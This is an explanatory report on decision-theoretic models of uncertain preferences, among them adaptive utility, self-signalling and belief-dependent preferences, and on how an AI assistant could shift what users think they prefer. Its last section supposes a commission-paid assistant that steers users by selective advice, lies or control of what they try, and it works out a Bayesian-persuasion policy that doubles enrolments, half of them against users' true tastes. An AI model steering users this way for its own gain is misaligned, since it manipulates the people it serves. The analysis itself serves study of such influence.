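# Formal models of how AI influence on user beliefs can change what users are judged to prefer

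## What does it mean to be unsure of your own preferences?

People often choose between things without knowing how much they would like them. Several decision theories, which are mathematical accounts of how to choose under uncertainty, represent this ignorance by treating a person's preferences as something she has beliefs about and can be wrong about. These theories bear on AI because an assistant can change those beliefs. Suppose a user who swims every Thursday evening asks an AI assistant what else she might do with the time, and it tells her that she would love pottery. She has never tried it, but she signs up for a class and gives up the swim. The class and the pool are the same as before the conversation, so her choice changed only because her beliefs about her own tastes did.

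### Utility, expected utility and Bayes' rule

A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers more. When she is unsure what an act will lead to, she can score it by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

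The advice depends on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, not just on their order. If the same three outcomes score 8, 4 and 2, their ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice reverses. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008), a doctoral thesis on choice with uncertain preferences, describes the usual way to measure these distances. The best available outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of anything in between is the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If an evening has a utility of 0.5, she is indifferent between it and a coin toss between the best evening on her list and the worst.

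Probabilities here are degrees of belief, and evidence changes them by Bayes' rule. The belief a person holds before a piece of evidence is her prior, and the belief she holds after it is her posterior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who becomes certain of some evidence, and learns nothing else, should adopt as her new probability for any claim the old probability of that claim given the evidence. Suppose that the walker hears a forecast of dry weather from a station that forecasts dry weather before 90 per cent of dry days and also, wrongly, before 30 per cent of rainy ones. Bayes' rule gives:

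P(rain | dry forecast) = P(dry forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(dry forecast) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 1/3.

Her probability of rain has fallen from a prior of 0.6 to a posterior of one third. On the original scores, leaving the umbrella at home is now worth about 6.7 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it.

The forecast changed her beliefs about the weather but left her utilities alone, as the standard theory generally assumes. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, point out that decision theorists allow new information to change a person's probabilities but not her utilities. The pottery student does not fit this theory very well.

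### From Simon's cheese to the preference parameter

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1953) remarked that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". He added that part of what an organism gets from trying something is information about its own pay-offs. Both remarks come from a short list of complications that he did not try to formalise, and the 1955 journal version keeps them. But the sentence about cheese begins with the claim that experience may "change the pay-off function", so Simon did not distinguish finding out that you like cheese from coming to like it.

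In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed adaptive utility, a theory of how people learn their own preferences. A person expects a certain utility from an experience, compares it with what she actually gets, and uses the difference to revise her beliefs about her own utility function by Bayes' rule. In the terms of their *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), a shopper who tries one brand after another is investing in information about her preferences, and the more she invests early on, the sooner she knows them.

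They also hoped that this kind of learning would explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that no fixed utility function can fit. In Houlding's version, people commonly prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires the utility of £3,000 to be more than 0.8 times that of £4,000, and the second requires it to be less. Houlding rejects the explanation because it would work only if a person learned about her tastes merely from being offered the two lotteries. The objection seems right for lotteries over money, where she learns almost nothing about herself from the offer. It doesn't apply to the cheese example, since eating cheese does give her evidence about her tastes.

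Houlding gives the utility function an unknown parameter, θ, which he calls the person's "state of mind" and which we will call the preference parameter. Each value of θ gives one complete ranking of the options, and the person assigns probabilities to these values as the walker does to the weather. The person's true preference is the ranking given by the actual value of θ, if there is one. Their judged preference is the ranking that someone attributes to them based on current beliefs about θ. Houlding's running example is a woman buying fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she cannot taste it before she buys it. In Houlding's theory, the value of θ does not depend on her views or wishes, so she cannot decide to prefer bananas, just as the walker cannot decide that it will stay dry.

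Some of the everyday evidence for uncertainty about θ is weaker than it looks. Houlding asks why anyone would test-drive a car, or why companies would give away free samples, if customers already knew how much they liked the product. But a driver who knows how she feels about stiff steering may still need a test drive to find out whether this car has it. The classical theory can account for this because she is learning about the car. A trial would clearly teach her about θ if she already knew the relevant facts about the car and still could not say how much she would enjoy it. Most real trials probably teach people something about both the product and their preferences.

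*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) describes a view, common among economists, that talk of preferences is shorthand for patterns of behaviour. On this view, a person strictly prefers one thing to another if she never chooses the other when both are available. A user who reliably picks pottery over swimming would therefore prefer pottery and could not be mistaken about it, so the question of being unsure of her own preferences would not arise. Strohmaier and Messerli themselves take preferences to be mental states that guide choice. A model with θ needs something like this, because θ has to represent a fact about the person that her choices can fail to match.

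### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, and later sections reuse it. Option A is familiar (such as the Thursday swim), and the user knows it is worth 0.5 to her. Option B is new (the pottery class). It is worth 1 to her if θ = 1 and 0 if θ = 0. Before she talks to any assistant, she assigns θ = 1 a probability of 0.3.

| Option | Utility if θ = 1 | Utility if θ = 0 | Value to the user when P(θ = 1) = 0.3 |
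|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (new) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

She values B at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. This is B's "adaptive utility", the average of its utilities under her possible utility functions, weighted by her beliefs about θ. The average makes sense only if the utilities in the two columns are commensurable, meaning that they are on a common scale. Since 0.3 is less than 0.5, she judges that she prefers A. She truly prefers B if θ = 1 and A if θ = 0, so by her own beliefs, there is a 30% chance that her judgment is wrong.

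The value of B equals her probability for θ = 1, so her judged preference switches when that probability passes 0.5. Ordinary evidence may not raise it that far. Suppose she spends an hour kneading clay at a friend's house and enjoys it, and she thinks such enjoyment has a probability of 0.8 if θ = 1 and 0.4 if θ = 0. Her posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46, so she still goes swimming, though she thinks better of pottery than before. The assistant's one sentence in the opening case must therefore have changed her belief more than that hour with the clay would have.

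### Beliefs about the world, beliefs about θ, and θ itself

As in the umbrella case, an AI system could get this user to choose B by changing her beliefs about the world, and we can model this without θ. If it tells her that the pool often closes without notice, she may come to think she has only a 40 per cent chance of a swim, with a wasted trip worth 0. Option A is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so she picks B, even though she still values pottery at 0.3.

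The system could instead change her beliefs about θ. If it tells her that she would love pottery and her probability for θ = 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.6, she comes to prefer B to A, although neither θ nor the facts about the class and the pool have changed. Switching to B makes her better off if θ is 1, but if θ is 0, she gives up an evening worth 0.5 to her for one worth nothing.

Or the system could change θ. Months of encouragement and practice might lead someone who would have got nothing out of pottery to enjoy it. This is preference change in the strict sense, which Houlding's theory rules out by assumption.

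In each of these cases, an onlooker sees the same thing, a woman signing up for a pottery class. A single message can also work in more than one way. Houlding imagines a customer choosing between two cake shops, the second of which sells either carrot cake or sponge. If the owner picks the day's cake at random, she learns nothing about herself from seeing which one is on sale. If she thinks he is good at guessing what his customers want, her beliefs about the cake on sale are linked to her beliefs about her own tastes, so seeing carrot cake in the window is some evidence that she would prefer it. A recommendation from an assistant that knows a user well could work the same way. The fact that the system picked something for her is a fact about the world, and the user may reasonably treat it as evidence about θ.

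### The user's judgement and the system's estimate

The assistant, like the user, can have beliefs about θ. If it has data on thousands of similar people who tried pottery, it might give θ = 1 a probability of 0.8. It then judges that she prefers B, while she judges that she prefers A, and θ determines her true preference. Either of them can revise their judgment without the other knowing. A statement that she "prefers A" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is judging.

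In much work on machines that learn preferences, only the machine is uncertain about what the human wants. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot holds a probability distribution over possible reward functions (the scores it might try to maximise) and can ask a human which of two actions she prefers. Her answers are noisy, but the model assumes that she knows the correct reward function. This assumption is reasonable for the paper's tasks. In one of them, the robot has to move a yellow cup to a spot the human has in mind, and she presumably knows which spot she means.

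*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown pay-offs, like a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, the human does not know her own reward function and learns it from the rewards she receives. The robot trying to help her sees which options she picks but never sees the rewards. The paper shows that a human who does better on her own does not necessarily do better with the robot's help. How well her choices communicate the rewards she has observed can matter more.

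In the worked example, a system that assumes the user knows θ will infer from her choice of A that θ is probably 0, because a person who knew that θ = 1 would have chosen B. But her choice shows only that she puts the probability of θ = 1 below a half. Conversely, if the assistant's remark has just raised that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the same system will count her enrolment as evidence that she loves pottery, even though she still hasn't tried it.

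## How can beliefs about your own preferences enter the value of an action?

A user who thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of loving pottery can use that belief to estimate how much she would enjoy a class. She may also care about what choosing the class would show about her, for instance that she is creative. Adaptive utility covers only the expected enjoyment, while a theory called self-signalling also includes the wish to learn something good about oneself.

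### Averaging over possible tastes

For any number of possible values of θ, Houlding writes the average that gave pottery its value of 0.3 as:

adaptive utility = E[u(action | θ)] = P(θ₁) × u(action | θ₁) + … + P(θₙ) × u(action | θₙ)

If the action has uncertain results, each u(action | θ) is already an expected utility. The person therefore averages twice, once over what might happen and once over how much she might like it. Boutilier (2003) calls the result "expected expected utility" in a study of how software agents should decide for users whose utility functions they do not know for certain.

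It isn't obvious that she should average. She could act on whichever value of θ she thinks most likely, or choose the option that would disappoint her least if she turned out to be wrong. Houlding's case for averaging is a theorem. It assumes that her preferences obey the axioms of a standard version of expected utility theory, due to Anscombe and Aumann. One of these axioms is completeness, which requires that she can compare any two options. Given the axioms and her beliefs about θ, adaptive utility is the only function, apart from changes of zero point and unit, that meets two conditions:

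1. It gives one action at least as high a number as another exactly when she likes the one at least as much as the other.
2. It values a gamble between two actions at the probability-weighted average of their values.

A function of this kind exists because the definition constructs one. It meets the second condition because each u(action | θ) does, and averaging preserves the property. To show that no other function qualifies, Houlding describes each action by the utilities it might yield. The class then yields a utility of 1 with probability 0.3 and a utility of 0 with probability 0.7, instead of an evening at the potter's wheel. Every action becomes a lottery over numbers, and he applies Anscombe and Aumann's theorem again, this time to those lotteries. According to the theorem, only one function represents her preferences among them. Treating each number as its own utility and averaging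 gives that function, which is adaptive utility.

The argument assumes that the utilities can be measured on a common scale. Otherwise, she would have no reason to prefer the lottery with the higher average. The proof also assumes that her beliefs about θ are independent of her beliefs about the world, which rules out cases like the cake shop whose owner guesses what his customers want.

The theorem describes the person's own judged preference. Adaptive utility is certain to match her true preference only if she has no doubt about θ.

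Since she cannot choose θ in this theory, she also has nothing to gain by acting as if she held different beliefs about it. If she gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.3 but acts as if it were 0.6, she goes to pottery and expects 0.3 from the evening, when she could have expected 0.5 from the pool. Houlding makes the general point that, judged by her actual beliefs, the best action under other beliefs can never do better than the best action under her actual ones.

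### Trying an option to learn about yourself

In a single choice, a person who is unsure of her preferences behaves exactly like one who is sure of them. The user who values pottery at 0.3 because she might love it or get nothing from it will choose the same evening as someone who knows that pottery is worth 0.3 to her. Houlding accepts that his theory adds little to the classical one for single choices.

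The two people can choose differently when they have several evenings to fill. Suppose one class reveals θ. The user expects 0.3 from the first class. After that, she has a 0.3 chance of continuing with pottery, worth 1 an evening, and a 0.7 chance of returning to swimming, worth 0.5 an evening. Each later evening therefore has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Over n evenings, trying pottery first is worth 0.3 + 0.65(n − 1), and always swimming is worth 0.5n.

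| Evenings | Try pottery first | Always swim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 6.15 | 5.00 |

She expects to lose 0.2 by going to the first class instead of swimming, and to gain 0.15 on every evening after it, so trying pottery is worthwhile if she has at least three evenings, including the first. Someone who knew that pottery was worth 0.3 to her would never go. Cyert and DeGroot had this difference in mind when they described exploring one's tastes as an investment.

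Houlding's apple and banana example has the same structure as the pottery case, with every utility doubled. The apple is worth 1, and the banana is worth either 2 or 0. If p is the probability that the banana is worth 0 and there are n lunches ahead, trying the banana first is better whenever p is less than n/(n + 1). The shopper should therefore try it unless she is more than about 91 per cent sure that she won't like it with ten lunches ahead, or about 98 per cent sure with fifty. If she is going to try it, she should do so at once, because waiting leaves fewer lunches on which to use what she learns. In the pottery case with three evenings, for example, swimming first and trying the class second is worth 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.65 = 1.45, which is worse than never trying it.

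A single trial often resolves much less uncertainty than this. As Houlding notes, a disappointing banana may just have been unripe. Suppose each class gives the user only as much evidence about θ as the hour with the clay did. She would then still prefer the pool after one good class, so a class has no value as information unless she is prepared to take another. Two good classes in a row would raise her probability for θ = 1 to 0.63.

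To decide whether to start, she has to reason backwards. She finds the best choice for the last evening after every possible run of impressions, then does the same for the evening before, and so on to the first. With these numbers, the first class is worth taking only if she has at least seven evenings ahead of her.

Houlding argues, against Cyert and DeGroot, that the prospect of learning should not change a person's first choice if she will learn the same thing whatever she chooses. She has no reason to accept a worse first option for information that she will get anyway. If a friend is certain to tell the user after the first evening whether pottery is for her, she should swim that evening, since swimming first is worth 0.5 + 0.65(n − 1), which is always more than the 0.3 + 0.65(n − 1) from trying pottery first.

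But his reply works only if the first choice leaves the later ones open. Suppose that the user's probability for θ = 1 is 0.6 and that she must either commit now to three evenings of pottery, worth 1.8, or swim once and then decide about the other two. If she will learn nothing before deciding, swimming first is worth 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, and she should commit to pottery. If the friend will tell her the true value of θ before she decides, each of the last two evenings is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so swimming first is worth 2.1, and she should do that. Here the information changes her first choice, as Cyert and DeGroot claimed, even though the information doesn't depend on that choice.

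Some evidence suggests that people try things to inform later choices. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which shoppers try brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy the brand that currently looks best. However, these shoppers already knew how much they cared about clean clothes and were unsure only how well each brand cleans. The study therefore supports the idea that people try things to gain information, but it doesn't show that they do so to learn about θ.

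Working backwards through every possible history also takes a lot of computation, which Houlding calls the greatest obstacle to using the theory on real problems. He and Frank Coolen applied the theory to a small engineering case in which a manufacturer has a new system with two possible faults, A and B. The manufacturer is unsure how often each fault will occur and how much it will mind the consequences, such as lost customers. At each of three points it can permanently fix one fault, at a cost of 20 the first time, 40 the second and 60 the third.

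Given its initial beliefs, the manufacturer expects to lose about 21 if it leaves fault A alone and about 34 if it leaves fault B alone. If it can learn nothing more, it should fix B now and leave A, since fixing A at the next opportunity would cost 40. But if trial runs convinced it that A was both frequent and serious, the expected loss from A would rise to 70, and the later repair would be worthwhile. Houlding and Coolen limited the problem to three decisions to keep the calculations manageable.

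### Putting different tastes on one scale

All these averages require utilities under different values of θ to be measured on a common scale. Houlding shows what can go wrong when they are not, using an example with two actions, d₁ and d₂, and two values of θ that the person thinks equally likely.

| Action | Utility if θ₁ | Utility if θ₂ | Average | Utility if θ₂, times 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
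| d₁ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| d₂ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Under adaptive utility, she should choose d₂ on the original numbers and d₁ after the multiplication. Yet multiplying a utility function by 3 does not change the preferences it represents, so classical theory treats the two versions as the same function. Under θ₂ she prefers d₁ to d₂ in both versions and would make the same choices between gambles.

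The pottery example is just as fragile. If we multiply the utilities under θ = 1 by 3, swimming is worth 1.5 and pottery 3. The averages become 0.8 for swimming and 0.9 for pottery, so she chooses pottery even though her beliefs haven't changed. The multiplier in effect sets how much her possible love of pottery counts against her possible indifference to it. Adding a constant to all the utilities under one value of θ would not change this choice, because both options would gain equally, but it would affect a comparison of how well off she is under the two values of θ.

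Boutilier found that the problem goes away if, as Houlding explains it, every possible utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. We can then give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 under every value of θ, which fixes the utilities of the outcomes in between. This works well for someone who is unsure how cautious she is about money. In one of Houlding's examples, the prizes run from 0 to 100 and θ has three possible values, each for a different degree of caution. She likes 100 best and 0 least in every case, and a prize of 50 has a utility of about 0.75, 0.70 or 0.67, depending on θ.

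Houlding objects that many problems do not satisfy the condition. A shopper who is unsure whether she prefers apples or bananas has no fruit that is best under every value of θ, and the user likewise has no evening that is. If we added an option that the user would like best under every value of θ, such as dinner with her oldest friend, giving it a utility of 1 in both cases would still assume that she would enjoy it equally in both. Houlding points out that the strength of a preference may vary with θ even when everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes.

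His alternative is to treat an outcome and a value of θ as a pair. The person picks the best pair, which gets utility 1, and the worst pair, which gets 0. Then, for each value of θ, she compares the best outcome under that value with a gamble between these two pairs, and states the probability of the best pair that would make the gamble equally good. She does the same for the worst outcome under that value. These two probabilities fix the utility scale for that value of θ.

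Houlding illustrates the method with a patient choosing a treatment. She scores each result from 0 to 1 for side effects (s) and for speed of recovery (t), where 1 is best. Under θ₁ she cares only about speed, so her utility is t. Under θ₂ she cares about both equally, so it is 0.5s + 0.5t. She decides that the best pair is a perfect result under θ₁ and the worst is the worst possible result under θ₁. A perfect result under θ₂ seems to her as good as a 0.7 chance of the best pair, and the worst result under θ₂ as good as a 0.2 chance. The rescaled utility under θ₂ is therefore 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2, which runs from 0.2 to 0.7. (Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3 for the two constants, but those would put the worst result at 0.3.)

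The rescaling can change what the patient should do. Suppose she gives θ₁ a probability of 0.2 and has to choose between a fast treatment with terrible side effects (s = 0, t = 1) and a slower one with none (s = 1, t = 0.4). On the original scales, the slow treatment is better, with a value of 0.64 against 0.60. After rescaling, the fast one is better, with 0.56 against 0.52.

It is hard to see how she could be confident in the 0.7 and the 0.2. She has to get them by comparing a perfect recovery as someone who cares about both side effects and speed with a gamble on being someone who cares only about speed. Nobody can offer her that gamble, because no lottery can set her value of θ. Houlding admits that the task is "far from trivial" and replies that classical theory also relies on hypothetical choices. But someone could in principle run an ordinary hypothetical gamble and check her answer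 against what she does, whereas no choice she makes could show that her answer about θ was wrong.

He also sees that asking a person to rank every pair of outcome and θ could defeat the method's purpose, because she would have to know her preferences over all of them outright, and the theory is meant for people who don't. He therefore asks for at most two comparisons for each value of θ and takes the rest from the utility functions she started with. He suggests describing each value of θ in familiar terms, for example that bananas are as nice as her favourite food or as bad as her least favourite.

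That suggestion seems to work for modest questions of taste. If θ = 1 means that the user would enjoy pottery as much as the best evenings she has had, and θ = 0 means as little as the dullest, she can use her memories to compare both with a swim. The patient has no similar memories to use, because she is unsure how much speed should matter in the first place. Houlding thinks the comparisons may become impossible when θ has many possible values, and that the person would then have to pick utility functions whose general properties seem right. She could also give up completeness and leave some options unranked. If she wants a full ranking, someone has to set the scale by judgement, because it can't be inferred from her choices.

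### When an action is news about the person who takes it

In adaptive utility, a person who decides to go to a pottery class learns nothing about θ from the decision itself. She already knew the beliefs she based it on, and she gets new evidence only when she tries the wheel. Self-signalling assumes that people do learn about themselves from their choices. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) gives the example of a dieter who turns down a plate of cookies. One plate makes no difference to her weight, but refusing it is a sign that she has the self-control to become slim, and she may refuse partly to get that good news.

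For this to make sense, θ has to influence what she does even though she cannot observe it directly. Prelec and Bodner suppose that her "gut" knows θ while her conscious mind does not. She feels a pull towards the cookies but cannot tell in advance how strong it will prove, and her choice then gives her evidence about it. They write the total utility of choosing an option x as:

total utility = u(x, θ) + λ Σ V(θ) × [f(θ | x) − f(θ)], where the sum runs over the values of θ

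The outcome utility u(x, θ) is what the option x itself is worth to someone with that θ. The person's beliefs about θ are f(θ) before the choice and f(θ | x) once she has seen herself choose x. V(θ) is how pleased she would be to find out for certain that this was her θ. λ is the weight she puts on such news, so if λ is 0, only the outcome matters. The whole second term is the diagnostic utility, the gain or loss in her self-image from having made the choice.

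Philosophers have objected that if I do something to get good news about myself, the news can no longer be good. Prelec and Bodner deal with this by assuming that people interpret their own actions correctly. They discount their own good behaviour, as they would a stranger's, when the wish for good news could explain it. Someone who gives 25 cents to charity cannot conclude that she is generous, because even a person who cared nothing for the poor would have given 25 cents for the pleasure of thinking herself generous.

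The main example is Tom, who is deciding whether to have a casual sexual encounter. The temptation he feels is the sum of his lasting appetite for such encounters and the chemistry on this occasion. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and he cannot tell how much each contributes. Indulging is worth the temptation minus a fixed cost, T. Tom wants to have a low appetite, which he considers a matter of character, so V is 1 minus his appetite.

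Let the cost T be 2/3 and the weight λ be 1. If Tom cared only about the encounter, he would indulge whenever the temptation was above 2/3, which happens with probability 7/9. With diagnostic utility included, he indulges only when the temptation is above 1, which happens with probability 1/2. We can check that 1 is the right threshold. The average appetite is 1/3 among people who abstain below it and 2/3 among people who indulge above it, so indulging lowers Tom's self-image by 1/3 compared with abstaining. At a temptation of exactly 1, the encounter itself is worth 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so he is indifferent.

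The example also answers the philosophical objection. If nobody abstained for the sake of good news, people who abstained would have an average appetite of 2/9. Because some people do, abstaining is weaker evidence of a low appetite, and Tom has to estimate his own at 1/3. That is still lower than the 1/2 he started with, so the news loses only some of its value.

Tom's self-image does not improve on average, because half the time he abstains and it rises by 1/6, and half the time he indulges and it falls by 1/6. But whenever the temptation is between 2/3 and 1, he turns down an encounter whose benefits to him would have outweighed its drawbacks. In the model, then, the wish for good news makes him slightly worse off. Self-control would have to benefit him in some other way, for example by strengthening a habit, but Prelec and Bodner assume that Tom's actions cannot change his appetite.

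Harry, unlike Tom, doesn't mind having a strong appetite but would like to believe that he will rarely act on it. For Harry, V is 1 minus the long-run probability that he will indulge. With the same numbers, he behaves exactly as Tom does, because at a threshold of 1 a person's probability of indulging equals his appetite. An observer could not tell which man cared about his character and which about his future conduct.

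*A Response to Prelec* discusses similar conflicts between outcome and diagnostic utility, such as a former smoker's temptation to have a single cigarette. The cigarette would be pleasant and do little harm, but smoking it would be an unwelcome sign that he hasn't really quit.

Prelec and Bodner's best evidence that people act on this motive comes from an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky. Participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told half of them that an inborn heart condition that shortens life raises cold tolerance after exercise, and told the other half that the condition lowers it. Participants repeated the test after a minute on a treadmill, and the vast majority changed how long they held out in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, though this could not make their hearts any healthier.

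Adaptive utility can't explain this, because the participants changed their behaviour with no prospect of a better outcome. But the experiment concerned news about health, not preferences, and most participants didn't realise they had tried to influence the result. People who don't notice the motive can't discount it, so the experiment supports diagnostic utility better than it supports the assumption that people read their own actions correctly. Prelec and Bodner themselves say this assumption may not be the most psychologically accurate.

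What an action shows about a person also depends on her other reasons for doing it. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole study people who differ in altruism and greed and who care about their reputation or self-respect. Paying people for good deeds casts doubt on their motives, which can partly offset the payment's effect or even reduce the number of people who do good. The same reasoning applies to tastes. If the user's employer pays her to attend pottery classes, her attendance is weaker evidence, to her and to others, that she likes pottery.

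### Beliefs that are worth having for their own sake

The two theories also differ on the value of learning θ. In adaptive utility, information about θ is valuable only because it can improve later choices. If the user had to go swimming every Thursday whatever she learned, knowing θ would be worth nothing to her. In self-signalling, a change in her beliefs is itself a gain or a loss. Suppose she would be pleased to have a talent for enjoying pottery, with V = 1 if θ = 1, V = 0 if θ = 0 and λ = 1. If her probability for θ = 1 rises from 0.3 to 0.6, she gains 0.3 at once, even if she never attends a class and the rise was caused by someone else's remark.

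But she cannot expect a gain like that from trying pottery. If one class reveals θ, she has a 0.3 chance of gaining 0.7 and a 0.7 chance of losing 0.3, and these cancel out. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the beliefs a person might hold after seeing evidence always equals the belief she held before. So if her self-image rises and falls in proportion to her probabilities, it gives her no reason to seek or avoid the class.

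If disappointment would hurt more than confirmation would help, it is reasonable for someone who enjoys thinking she might be a potter to avoid finding out. *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Köszegi, 2006) models a person who gets utility from a favourable view of her own ability at an ambitious task. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule but still tends to become overconfident about which task suits her. If the ambitious task would also reveal more about her ability, she may at first behave as if she lacked confidence. In adaptive utility, the chance to learn about θ can only make an option more attractive, so the two theories predict different behaviour.

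Economists call preferences belief-dependent when a person's beliefs affect how good an outcome is for her. These beliefs need not be about herself. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) gives the example of a donor who enjoys thinking that her gift does a lot of good. She has 10 units of money and does not know what fraction of her gift will reach the recipient. The larger the fraction she expects to arrive, the more she wants to give. In the model, her best gift is 8 units if she expects half of it to arrive and 5 units if she expects a fifth.

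A donor who updated by Bayes' rule would always want to learn the true fraction. But suppose she knows she will persuade herself that the gift is as effective as it could be, whatever she hears. She would then give too much by her present standards, so she may prefer not to hear anything.

It is hard to tell from someone's choices how much they reflect her tastes and how much her beliefs, and Salonia argues that earlier theories of belief-dependent preferences did not solve this problem. He proposes to separate the two by letting people choose both what they will learn and which options they will have afterwards. In the donor's case, an experimenter could offer to tell her the fraction and let her commit in advance to a donation for each possible answer. If she wants the information only if she can commit in advance, she probably expects to distort it.

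The pottery case shows the difficulty even without such a test. A user might sign up for the class because she expects to enjoy it, because she wants to spend one evening finding out whether she does, or because she likes being the sort of person who goes. Her enrolment means that she currently judges an evening of pottery to be better than a swim only if she signed up for the first reason.

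## How can an AI system change what a user thinks she prefers?

Suppose the pottery studio pays the user's assistant a commission each time someone takes its class, so the assistant gains whenever she chooses B, whatever her tastes. Suppose also that the assistant knows her value of θ and cannot change it. It can still change which evening she thinks she would prefer by advising her selectively, lying to her, or controlling what she gets to try or what she believes her choices reveal about her.

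Among 100 users who all give θ = 1 a probability of 0.3 and are right on average, 30 would love pottery. With no advice, they would all swim and get 0.5 each. If the assistant told each user her true θ, 30 would take the class and 70 would swim, for an average of 0.65.

### Selective advice to a user who knows the rule

An assistant can steer a user even if she knows exactly how it decides what to tell her. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and Bayesian persuasion as the case where the recipient understands how the information was produced and updates her beliefs correctly.

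*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the theory with an example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must report whatever his investigation finds, but he chooses the tests and the witnesses. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

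The same numbers work on the user, who also starts at 0.3 and switches at 0.5. The assistant always recommends pottery if θ = 1, and it recommends pottery with probability 3/7 if θ = 0. Otherwise it recommends the pool. All 30 of the users who would love pottery hear the recommendation, and so do 30 of the other 70. A user who knows the rule and hears "pottery" therefore concludes:

P(θ = 1 | pottery recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

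She is now indifferent, and we assume that she follows the advice in a tie. This assumption has little effect on the result. If the assistant lowered 3/7 (about 0.43) to 0.42, she would strictly prefer pottery after a recommendation, and about 59 users in 100 would still take the class.

Half of the users who take the class truly prefer to swim. The average utility across all users is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as with no advice. The assistant knows what each user would enjoy, and this knowledge could add 0.15 to the average, but the average does not rise. The assistant earns 60 commissions instead of the 30 it would have earned with full honesty.

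If the assistant recommended pottery more often than this, users would stop following the recommendation. For example, if it recommended pottery to half of the users with θ = 0, a recommendation would raise a user's probability only to about 0.46, and she would go swimming. For a prior p below one half, the assistant can recommend pottery to at most a fraction p/(1 − p) of the users with θ = 0 and still have its recommendations followed. If her prior were already above one half, she would choose pottery anyway, and the assistant would do best to tell her nothing.

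A user who updates correctly can always ignore the advice, so she can't expect to lose by listening to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion may not be fully rational. But individual users can still gain or lose even when the average doesn't change: 30 users gain 0.5 each because they discover pottery, and 30 lose 0.5 each because they give up a swim for a class they don't enjoy.

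In this example, checking the advice helps the user only if the assistant does not expect her to check. The recommendation leaves her indifferent, so even a little more evidence is useful, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note about the judge. An hour with the clay could not change her mind on its own, but if she takes that hour after a recommendation and enrols only if she enjoys it, her average utility rises from 0.5 to 0.56. If the assistant expects this check, its best policy is to recommend pottery to six in seven of the users with θ = 0. A recommendation then raises her probability only to one third, an enjoyable hour raises it to exactly 0.5, and her average utility returns to 0.5. The assistant still gets 48 users in 100 to enrol.

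The user can do somewhat better if the assistant advises her on several related matters. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a user who guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and an AI adviser whose objective is to make her guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, the adviser's best policy makes her guesses no more accurate than they would be without advice. She can gain if they are linked, as her tastes for pottery and sculpture might be, because a message about one answer also carries information about the other. Yachbes and Tardos prove that her expected number of correct guesses is never more than 1.5 times what it would be without advice. Their best example, with six questions, achieves a ratio of about 1.26.

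### Can an AI assistant commit to a rule?

The 60 per cent result requires the assistant to stick to its rule. Once it knows θ = 0, it would always rather recommend pottery. A user who expects this learns nothing from the recommendation and goes swimming. The prosecutor cannot deviate in this way, because the law makes him report what he finds.

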